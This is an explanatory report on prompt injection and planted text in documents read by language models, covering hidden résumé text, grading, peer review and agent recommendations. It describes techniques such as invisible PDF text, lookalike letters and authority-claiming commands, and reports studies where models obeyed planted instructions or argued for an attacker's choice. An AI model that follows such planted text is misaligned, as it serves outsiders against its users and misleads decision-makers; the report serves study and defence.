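# The attack surface of AI systems that read untrusted content, and how it grows as decisions are delegated to models

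## What changes when a model reads text written by outsiders?

A large language model takes in text and generates a continuation. In the first popular chat services, most of the input came from the user. Models now also read résumés for employers, manuscripts for scientific reviewers, incoming mail for office workers and product pages for shoppers, and their output determines decisions or triggers actions. Some of this text comes from outsiders, people who are neither the model's user nor its operator (the organisation that deploys it), some of whom stand to gain from a particular output.

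*Untrusted content* is text or files that an outsider can write or alter. Even a truthful résumé is untrusted content, because the applicant wrote it. *Planted text* is anything an outsider puts into that content to sway a model. An *entry point* is any place where outsiders' text reaches a model whose output somebody uses. A system's *attack surface* is all of its entry points, together with what an attacker can affect through each one.

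### One stream of text

In a résumé screener, for example, the operator writes standing instructions, perhaps to score every applicant against a job description. The recruiter adds a request about one vacancy, and the software attaches the applicant's résumé. The model receives all of this as one document, though a person would think of it as three documents by three authors.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a software library that runs language models, explains that a template converts a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Control tokens, which vary by model, often mark where each speaker's turn begins, but the conversation is "still just a sequence of tokens". This is also true for an *agent*, a model that can take actions through tools such as a mail account, a web browser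 or a payment service. When a tool fetches a web page, the page joins the sequence under its own marker.

Developers intend these markers to rank text by its source. The operator's text should take priority over the user's, and the model should use a fetched page as information but never follow instructions in it. However, nothing in the model's architecture enforces this ranking. The markers are part of the input, and the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them.

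Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never executes the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it has no built-in distinction between an instruction and the material the instruction applies to. Prompt injection may therefore never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

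That argument rests on how models are designed, but researchers have also tried to measure the failure. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal score for how well a model separates the two. No model they tested achieved high separation, and the usual remedies (careful prompting, further training) either helped little or made the model less useful. Those early-2024 models are now old, but later work has looked for the cause inside newer ones.

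Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state which role marker the model had just read. They trained it on neutral web passages, wrapping the same passages in each role's marker in turn so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put real users' messages under the marker for tool output. If the marker governed how the model represented the text, the classifier should have found almost no sign of a user. Across four models, it still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent and that of "tool" at no more than 20 per cent, so the style of the text affected the models' representation of it more than the label did.

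The same measurement predicted the model's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command fixed and varied its surroundings. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted) was 2 per cent when the model registered the command least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it did so most strongly.

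This result has two limits. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the same internal pattern in the largest commercial systems. In the same paper, plain, familiar planted commands mostly failed, succeeding only 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models recognising such attacks from training, without having learned to track where text comes from. If they are right, a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

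The lack of a boundary between instructions and data may not be permanent. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture that applies a fixed rotation to the internal representation of every data token, so that instructions and data differ from the model's first layer onward. Ordinary models represent both in the same way. The altered models separated the two better by the measure of Zverev and colleagues, even without safety training. This is a partial answer to David C, whose claim concerns current models. However, the surrounding software must still label each token correctly, and much planted text can influence a model without looking like an instruction.

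### Planted commands and planted facts

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing what its maker forbids. The distinction matters to anyone who builds on a model because an injection can make the application act against its own user, while a jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor.

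*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) defined *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model is likely to read, and those instructions change what the model does for its user or operator. Early work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In an indirect attack, the attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the victim. Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, could read whatever page a user had open in the browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page affected it even when the user could not see them. They noted that an attacker could also push a prepared page up the search results, leave text in a shared code repository, email an assistant that processes mail, or get users to copy and paste a snippet. They argued that when a model processes retrieved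 text, it is doing something close to running unknown code.

Indirect prompt injection requires an instruction, but an outsider can often get the same result without one. In *instruction injection*, the planted text contains a command, such as to rate an applicant highly. In *data injection*, it contains no command, only false or padded material, such as a list of skills the applicant lacks. Both occur in real job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no explicit instruction in more than 90 per cent of the planted passages they detected.

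Invented qualifications can be a more reliable attack on résumé screeners than commands to the model, possibly because many screening systems break a résumé into fields (education, employers, skills) before scoring it. *ResumeShield* (2026) gives this explanation, citing a production study. A command fits none of the fields and may be dropped before scoring, whereas a false skill goes into a field that the scorer reads.

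Text written by outsiders can therefore mislead a model in two ways, through instructions and through false claims. A model that never followed instructions in a document would be safe from instruction injection, but a padded skills list would still mislead it, because its job is to weigh what a résumé says. Human recruiters can also be misled by lies they can see, but a model can read lies placed where no recruiter will look.

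### What a person sees and what software extracts

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page, along with text that software can extract without displaying the page. This text lets people search a document, copy from it or have it read aloud. A model often gets the extracted text, which may not match the page a person sees.

Zhang and colleagues describe four ways to hide text in a PDF from human readers while software can still extract it. An author can colour the text to match the background, shrink it until it is too small to notice, place it beyond the edge of the page or behind another object, or put it in a layer that extraction software reads but a PDF viewer does not display. An ordinary PDF editor can do all of these.

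The trick is older than language models. In the early years of search-engine optimisation, site owners filled pages with white keywords on a white background to rank higher. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, draws the parallel but notes that a search engine used the hidden words to decide where a page ranked, whereas a language model uses them to decide what to conclude. In the terms above, keyword stuffing was data injection, and that half of the problem has changed little. Instruction injection arrived with language models because they can follow instructions written in a sentence, which a keyword index could not do.

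A small experiment published in November 2026 shows how hard it is, even for assistants that are on their guard, to distinguish a document's legitimate content from text planted in it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes two versions of an algebra quiz with identical printed pages containing five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer also contained additions that were invisible on the page. These included a sixth problem, which was an ordinary quadratic equation, requests that an AI solver identify itself and deal with a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining*. Claude and Codex received each file in a fresh session with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet.

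Given the plain version, Claude and Codex solved only the problems on the page. Given the altered version, both also correctly solved the hidden sixth problem. Claude noted on its answer sheet that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as document content, not as instructions, and then solved the hidden equation. Neither reproduced the film phrase, complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity.

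Howard recorded one run per assistant per version and had no control over how either product processed the PDF, so the result cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. The assistants arguably behaved quite well, since Claude disclosed the discrepancy and a teacher who read the sheet could strike out the extra answer. The case is still useful because every problem on a quiz is a command that the user wanted carried out, so a filter that removed all instructions from the document would have removed the quiz. The assistants had to determine how far the user's request extended, and they based that on the file. Howard treats this question of scope as the difference between data and authority.

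### Verdicts and actions

Planted text can corrupt a *verdict*, such as a score, ranking, summary or approval that somebody relies on, or hijack an *action*, so that an agent sends data, runs code or pays money on the attacker's behalf. Greshake and colleagues already listed both threats in 2023, including slanted summaries, undisclosed advertising, theft of personal data, and messages that spread themselves from one mail assistant to the next.

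An outsider can corrupt a model's decision with very little access. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested personal agents built on GPT-5 that recommended one of three options to a user. The attacker provided one of the options and could write only the text attached to it. The attacker could not see the user's private information, change the published facts about any option or give the agent new permissions. Instructions planted in that text still led the agent to favour the attacker's option and to argue for it using what the agent legitimately knew about the user. Compared with neutral text, the instructions raised the share of users who authorised that option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three test environments.

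Those users were language models, and the promoted option always met the user's core requirements, so the figures do not apply to human shoppers. Leaving the final decision to the user still gave little protection, because the user based it on reasons the same agent supplied.

The actions a hijacked model can take depend on its *privileges*, meaning what the operator or user allows it to read, change or send. Security engineers already had a name for this pattern, the "confused deputy", in which a component with high privileges performs a task for someone who has few. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies and advises designers to assume that, at worst, an injection lets an attacker do anything they could do with direct access to the model's tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that the damage can also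 be delayed, because a planted document can alter what an agent stores in memory and so change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

The two kinds of harm cannot be separated once software acts on a model's verdict without human review. If a low score automatically triggers a rejection letter, giving the score also sends the letter.

### The lethal trifecta

Many developers now use a simple test from Willison to judge whether a system is open to data theft, one kind of hijacked action. A system is vulnerable when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the lethal trifecta. Theft requires all three because text planted in the untrusted content must redirect the agent, and the agent must be able to reach the private data and send it out.

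Users can give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out without noticing that they have combined them. A tool that reads email supplies the first two, because an inbox is private and anyone can write to it. The third can be inconspicuous, since an agent that loads an image from a web address can put stolen information in the address. Willison advises removing one of the three altogether, and vendors who repair such leaks usually block the way data is sent out.

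As Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), the test covers only data theft. Meta's guidance for agent developers also covers actions forced on a user's behalf and disruption of systems. The test leaves out attacks that change a model's verdicts, too. A résumé screener with no access to private records and no internet connection meets only one of the three conditions, yet an applicant can still shift its scores. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests so that stolen data cannot easily leave. But OpenAI acknowledges, in a description reproduced in Willison's archive of posts on the trifecta, that planted text could still affect the accuracy of an answer.

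### Five points of comparison

Hiring tools, mail assistants and coding agents differ so much that an attack's success rate on one is a poor guide to its success rate on another. They can still be compared on five points.

The risk depends partly on who can write the text. An applicant puts a name to a résumé and can lose the job over what it contains, while almost anyone can send an email. The choice of model also matters because some resist planted text better than others, as the single outlier in the tests by Ye and colleagues showed. What the output decides or does limits the damage. A later check may catch a mistake, but a recruiter who opens the résumé sees the printed page, which does not show the planted text. *Delegation* matters here because it means giving a model a decision or action that a person used to take or check. Finally, what the writer gains affects how many people will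 try. Laboratory tests are weakest on this point because the experimenter supplies the attacker and the motive, and in the case of Howard's sixth problem, nobody stood to gain.

| Case | Who can write the text | Which model reads it | What the output decides or does | What check follows | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra quiz (Howard) | Whoever makes or alters the PDF | Claude and Codex | Fills an answer sheet | A person may read the sheet | Nothing, in the test |
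| Product recommendation (Wang and colleagues) | The provider of one option | An agent built on GPT-5 | Recommends an option and argues for it | The user accepts or declines | The user's choice of its product |
| Mail assistant (Willison) | Anyone who can send an email | Whichever model the assistant runs on | Reads, forwards or deletes mail | The user's approval, if the assistant asks for it | Private data, such as password-reset messages |

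## What happens when applicants write the documents that models score?

The best evidence that people use planted text in practice comes from hiring. The applicant writes the résumé, a model may score it before anyone reads it, and whether the applicant gets an interview can depend on the score.

### How many résumés contain hidden text?

The recruitment platform hireEZ gave Zhang and colleagues 196,682 résumés with names and contact details removed. The Applicant Match set holds 83,277 of them, sampled from hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 form the ATS set, named after applicant tracking systems, the software that collects and sorts applications. They come from several providers and span July 2019 to December 2025.

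General-purpose prompt injection detectors did badly on these files. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99 per cent of its alarms were false. PromptGuard and PromptArmor were designed to catch commands, and a hidden list of skills reads like an ordinary list of skills, not a command.

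The team therefore built two detectors that compare what a file displays with what software extracts from it. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first applies four rules, which flag text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly matches the background colour, lies in a region where the pixels hardly vary, or leaves almost no ink on the rendered page. These rules flag about 2 per cent of résumés. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged excerpts and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a watermark left by a file converter. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer instead gives the rendered pages and the extracted text to a model that can read images, and asks it which passages a human reader could not see.

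Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 résumés. They agreed that 517 contained planted text and that 61,151 did not. The cascade alone flagged another 276, and the visual comparison alone flagged 85. The researchers checked samples by hand. All 100 of the jointly flagged résumés they checked contained deliberate hidden text. So did 60 of 100 that only the cascade had flagged and 41 of the 85 that only the visual comparison had flagged. By these figures, 86.1 per cent of the résumés the cascade flagged contained such text, compared with 92.7 per cent for the visual comparison. The team used the cascade for the full count because it was 18 times faster and cost about a hundredth of a cent per file.

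The cascade flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19 per cent of the Applicant Match set and 0.91 per cent of the ATS set. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because a detector can miss injections, but their own checks do not quite support that. In the sample that both detectors processed, the cascade raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 injections that the visual comparison caught, so its known errors inflate the count. Removing false alarms at that rate would lower the overall share to about 0.9 per cent. Injections that both detectors missed could raise it again. The team found none in 100 résumés that both had cleared, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of 2 or 3 per cent. About 1 per cent is a fair estimate, but the true share could be higher or lower.

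Very few of these résumés contained instructions for a model. Data injection, most often a hidden list of skills, made up 90.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the Applicant Match set and 95.7 per cent in the ATS set. The remaining résumés, roughly 140, contained instructions and made up about one in 1,400 of the whole collection. Most of them combined several well-known tricks. None used the machine-optimised strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that appear in much academic work on attacks.

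The practice occurred across fields and levels of seniority. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants, but its rate was near the average. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest.

Some of the hidden text was probably never meant for a language model. The ATS set contains hidden skills and job requirements from 2019, when applicants were trying to beat keyword searches. Some applicants may also have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text, co-author Tianlong Chen notes in Kingery (2026), *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news release about the study.

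### Is the practice growing?

According to the paper's abstract, the prevalence of injected résumés has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. But the introduction reports that their share spiked in 2024 and then declined slightly, while their number kept growing. The results section supports the introduction's account.

In the ATS set, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to late 2023. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. That is within the earlier range, so "slightly" understates the fall. The Applicant Match set begins in July 2024, near the peak, and its share fell from around 1.5 per cent to around 1.0 per cent by late 2025.

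The claim that the number of injected résumés grew rests on the Applicant Match set alone. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each month's share by the number of résumés the product received that month, and they had no comparable totals for the ATS set. Kingery writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025", which are the first and last months of the Applicant Match set. The figure must be a count, since the share fell over those months. If it is right, the number of résumés the product received each month must have grown about tenfold, and the increase in injected résumés came from that growth, not from applicants becoming more likely to cheat.

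The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 rise and that fear of detection caused the later fall, but they tested neither explanation. Instructions made up 9.5 per cent of injections in the more recent Applicant Match set and 4.3 per cent in the ATS set, so instructions may be a growing share of injections even as hidden text becomes less common overall. But the two sets draw on different applicants, which could also explain the difference.

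### Why ManpowerGroup's figure is ten times higher

The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, reports a much larger number. ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, detects hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10 per cent of those it scans with AI. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, reports that the figure covers only résumés that went through a new system called Sophie. Max Leaming, the firm's head of data science, would say only that the share across all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage".

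Part of the gap may come from what each organisation counts. ManpowerGroup reports hidden text, while Zhang and colleagues counted only hidden text that GPT-5 judged to be manipulation. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because even the initial rules flagged only about 2 per cent of hireEZ's résumés. ManpowerGroup may also attract different applicants, send an unrepresentative selection of résumés to Sophie or use a more sensitive detector. Neither article describes its method, so it is impossible to tell which of these explanations is right.

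Greenhouse, a hiring platform that processes about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1 per cent of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, which is close to the hireEZ result. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and hireEZ has built both detectors into its product. But the hireEZ figure deserves the most weight because it is the only one with a published method and hand-checked error rates.

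### Does the planted text work?

The large count cannot answer this. The hireEZ data include no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to experiment on live screening systems.

Some applicants say that hidden prompts helped them. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé and six from about 30 with hidden prompts. She may have applied for different jobs or at a better time, and people whose hidden prompts failed have less reason to talk to a reporter. Recruiters mostly say that the trick no longer works. Leaming told Dodds that the odds had been "okay" two years earlier and were now "incredibly slim", though his employer wants applicants to believe this.

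Controlled experiments give a clearer answer, at least for particular models. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini to rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added one sentence to one résumé. The sentence praised the candidate in some rounds and told the model to place the candidate above everyone else in others. In some pools, all ten candidates had equal experience, while in others, five had ten years' experience and five had five years'. The table gives the average number of places gained and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the candidate moved up.

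| Candidate with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| More experienced, mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Among ten equally qualified applicants, the average rank is 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved applicants up by nearly that much in response to a single sentence of praise that contained no new facts. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often obeyed a command.

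Baxi and colleagues conclude that the attack is weaker when candidates differ in quality, and that a weaker candidate can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one. Their figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 look worse than that, since the command worked at least as well in mixed pools as among equally qualified candidates. Five less experienced candidates can average no lower than eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the one with the command first or second, ahead of people with twice the experience.

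Among evenly matched applicants, adding a sentence to a résumé gave almost no advantage with DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80 per cent of the résumés had one, because it no longer set anyone apart. The practice is far less common among real applicants. If about 1 per cent of résumés contain hidden text, a pool of a hundred will contain one on average, and the experiment found the largest gains when only one résumé had an injection.

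The experiment used one job description, one résumé template and two models. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more models on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job postings. Each model rated a candidate as no match, potential match or strong match, and an attack succeeded if the candidate moved up at least one class. Averaged over four kinds of planted text, the success rate ranged from about 14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the text near the end of the profile, to 95 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

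The 95 per cent figure came from GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting, where the model does little intermediate work before answering. At the high setting, the attack succeeded in 17 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was placed. An employer who chose the faster, cheaper setting of the same model would have had a far more vulnerable screener.

Success also depended on the kind of text. On the small open models that Mu and colleagues tested, hidden keywords had the lowest success rates, at 9 to 23 per cent, followed by direct commands at 18 to 33 per cent and invented work experience at 27 to 46 per cent. The most effective text, at 49 to 81 per cent, falsely announced that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements, and in places also told the model how to classify the applicant. Hidden skills lists, the most common trick in the hireEZ data, are thus close to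 the least effective type in this test. The test may understate how well they work, because these models read the whole profile as text, whereas the screeners that *ResumeShield* describes read it field by field.

Step-by-step reasoning can make a manipulated recommendation harder for a recruiter to catch. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen 3 30B, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, on three CVs for a data science post. The weakest CV belonged to a supermarket cashier and contained a hidden command to recommend him, which both versions followed. The standard version invented technical skills, which a recruiter could have caught by looking at the CV. The reasoning version invented nothing and argued that he was a good cultural fit because the job was in Mannheim and he was a native German speaker. A recruiter who checked those facts would have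 found them correct. When the command was more elaborate and partly absurd, however, the reasoning version wrote in its letter that it had "reframed" a weakness. Wirth reports individual outputs without success rates, so the paper doesn't show how often a manipulated recommendation would survive a human check.

### Grading

The most reassuring results come from grading. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a Wharton School report, describes roughly 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Each model scored papers from 0 to 10 on a fixed rubric, with and without a hidden demand for full marks. The demand was either one sentence or a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions, and it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the paper.

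Commands planted in research papers raised the scores given by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose by more than 10 points when long commands appeared at the beginning or middle of the papers. The same commands had no effect at the end. GPT-4o mini, the only older and smaller model in the study, raised its scores by nearly 20 points on average and was most vulnerable to commands at the end. A developer who tested only one position could therefore have missed the weakness in either model.

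GPT-5.2 resisted attacks even with its reasoning switched off, which seems to conflict with the attack success rates of 90 per cent and more that Mu and colleagues recorded for GPT-5 at its minimal setting. The newer model may simply be better trained, but the tests also differed. A three-class scale counts a small change in assessment as a success, and the résumé test included invented experience and false job requirements, while Wanjura and colleagues tested only commands. This last difference matters most for hiring, where most planted text contains no commands.

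The models that resisted the planted text mentioned it in only 1.4 per cent of the frontier-model trials, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the most resistant, did so in only 0.1 per cent. A teacher or recruiter who relies on such a model gets a sound score but does not learn that somebody tried to change it.

An unprotected system can do much worse. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test on national exam essays using a simple grading prompt with no protection. A planted command raised the marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and by as many as 16. One remedy the paper suggests is to include rules in the prompt against following instructions found in an essay.

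### Loans, insurance, benefits and medical notes

Other institutions also base decisions on documents written by an interested party. Kingery reports Chen as saying that any system that uses AI to "score, filter or decide" could face similar attacks, with visa applications and electronic exams among his examples. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) argues the same for research grants, because the applicant supplies the text that the model evaluates. Both arguments are based on the structure of the task and include no counts of real cases.

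The hiring and grading studies do not show whether models read loan applications, insurance claims, benefit claims or medical notes in live use. They report no cases of planted text in real documents of these kinds, but do not rule it out. There is some laboratory work on lending and medicine.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that assessed a loan application from a fictional dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wanted to borrow 3,064 dollars. The model approved a version in flawless English and rejected one with the same finances but frequent grammatical errors. The reasons quoted for the rejection concern her credit score, which was the same in both. One pair of answers cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that an applicant could gain from wording alone, which a filter for hidden text or commands would not detect. The danger depends on how much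 free text the lender lets the model read. An applicant has little opportunity to influence a model that receives only income, debts and a credit score from verified sources.

Baxi and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper by Clusmann and colleagues on prompt injection attacks in oncology against models that read both images and text. Such research tests whether planted material can mislead a model, not whether anyone has put it into a patient's file or why they would. The motive is less obvious than in hiring, because a patient usually wants a correct diagnosis, but it becomes clearer when the same record supports a claim for payment.

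None of these studies tested insurance or benefit claims, even in a laboratory. Claimants have an incentive similar to applicants', but their reward is money. Claims also often include invoices, certificates and letters written by other people, who could plant text to manipulate the model too. An investigator may later compare the claim with a damaged car or a medical examination, which is a stronger check than most résumés get, but only if the claim has not already been decided on the model's verdict.

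A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that these files are free of hidden text. Applicants were hiding text in résumés by 2019, but nobody published a large-scale count until 2026. The cascade detector's rules examine font size, colour and ink, none of which is specific to hiring. An insurer or benefits office could therefore run the same check on its own PDFs for about a hundredth of a cent each. It would still need to adapt the step where a model judges intent, and the check would not find false statements in visible text.

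## What happens when models help judge research papers and court filings?

Employers and schools choose the models that score résumés and essays. In peer review, where researchers assess one another's papers before publication, the model is often a chatbot that a reviewer uses privately, sometimes against the rules. Some authors now hide text in their papers for a chatbot to read, in case a reviewer uses one, and a litigant in Connecticut hid similar text in his court filings.

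### Hidden requests for praise

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post work before peer review, contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. Most came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said the authors would withdraw one paper. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI.

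Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases a few days later and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review, with four major strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. A reviewer would find these outlines harder to notice because the resulting review contains some criticism and looks balanced. Much of the wording was identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied a template.

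Eighteen is a minimum. Authors gain most from planted text while a paper is under review, and they can delete it before posting a public version. Most submission systems are closed to outsiders, so Lin could find only text that authors had forgotten to delete. His method also depended on familiar wording. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) replaced some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and found that the instructions still worked, although a keyword search would probably miss them.

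Authors who defend the practice call it a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who break a ban on AI. Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as one to review a different paper. All 18 papers contained instructions that would benefit their authors. The defence also applies only if the reviewer is breaking a rule, and publishers' rules differ. When Lin wrote, Elsevier prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it.

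Lin calls hidden prompts a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fraud, because some authors may have copied the text without much thought. Conferences have been harsher. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) classed hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct for its 2026 meeting. In a statement that Nair quotes in an article for the publishing-services company Enago, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compares hiding them to offering a bribe, which makes an author guilty even though the reviewer is forbidden to take it.

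### Why the experiments disagree

In published tests, the effect of these instructions ranges from almost none to complete control. Collu and colleagues added an instruction found in a real preprint to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses, and its ratings barely changed, partly because it had already given both papers at least 8 out of 10 without the instruction.

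Four other teams ran larger tests:

- Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. He counted any rating of "borderline accept" or better as an acceptance.
- Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, used 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. They altered the font so that a person saw ordinary text where software extracted an instruction.
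- Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a benchmark from an overlapping team, used the same font trick on 898 papers and 12 models. They looked at the papers that each model had scored below 8 without the attack, and counted how many then reached 8.
- Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 trials on the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots, using papers published before November 2022.

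| Test | Model | What the planted text asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues | GPT-4o | A positive review without criticism | Average ratings of two papers: 8.3 to 8.7, and 8 to 8 |
| Keuper | GPT-5-mini | High scores and emphasis on strengths | Papers accepted: 54% to 100% |
| Keuper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same | Papers accepted: 94% to 100% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | A positive review without criticism | Average rating: 6.86 to 7.21 |
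| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | A score of 10 out of 10 | 30% of papers scored 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | A score of 10 out of 10 | About 57% of papers scored 10 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | A positive review | About 8% of lower-scored papers reached 8 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | A positive review | 67% of lower-scored papers reached 8 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | A positive review | 1.8% of lower-scored papers reached 8 |
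| Torrielli and colleagues | ChatGPT | Various instructions | ChatGPT followed 78% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Gemini | Various instructions | Gemini followed 86% |

Three of these studies tested GPT-5-mini, which looks unable to resist manipulation in Keuper's and fairly resistant in the other two. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A paper that moves from 5 to 6 on ICLR's scale goes from rejected to accepted in Keuper's count, but it adds only one point to the total when scores are averaged. This cannot explain the whole difference, because at least 46 per cent of papers must have moved up in Keuper's test, while in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5-mini raised its score for only 10 to 20 per cent of the papers it had first scored below 8, depending on the conference.

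The wording probably matters more. Keuper's planted text asked for high scores, while the general instruction in the other two studies asked only for a positive review. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for a perfect score, it gave one in 30 per cent of cases, which it had never done before. Li and colleagues varied the wording, position and number of repetitions on Gemini 3 Flash and found that wording had the largest effect, with their strongest version controlling the outcome almost completely.

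Keuper also made the attack easier. In his main experiment, he put the text directly before the converted paper, where a user's request normally goes, instead of hiding it in a PDF. This placement may have helped, because Ye and colleagues' tests of role markers, described earlier, found that planted commands worked far better when a model registered them as the user's words. The reviewing instructions also differed. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible score. In Lin's informal test, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Nobody has varied all these conditions one at a time on GPT-5-mini, so their separate effects are unknown.

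Keuper's figure of 100 per cent should be compared with how often the models gave accepting scores without an attack. Among the six models that used the rating scale reliably or nearly so, the rate without planted text ran from 54 to 99 per cent, which limited how far an attack could raise it. Human reviewers gave the same papers accepting scores 43 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues found similar leniency in GPT-5-mini, which, with no attack, gave 479 of 500 rejected ICLR papers a score that met the acceptance threshold they had derived from human ratings.

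Keuper's study found the clearest evidence of control when the planted text asked for *low* scores. Five of the ten models then accepted no papers. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had previously accepted 94 per cent. Authors have no reason to plant such text in their own papers, but the result shows that one or two sentences could outweigh everything else in the manuscript.

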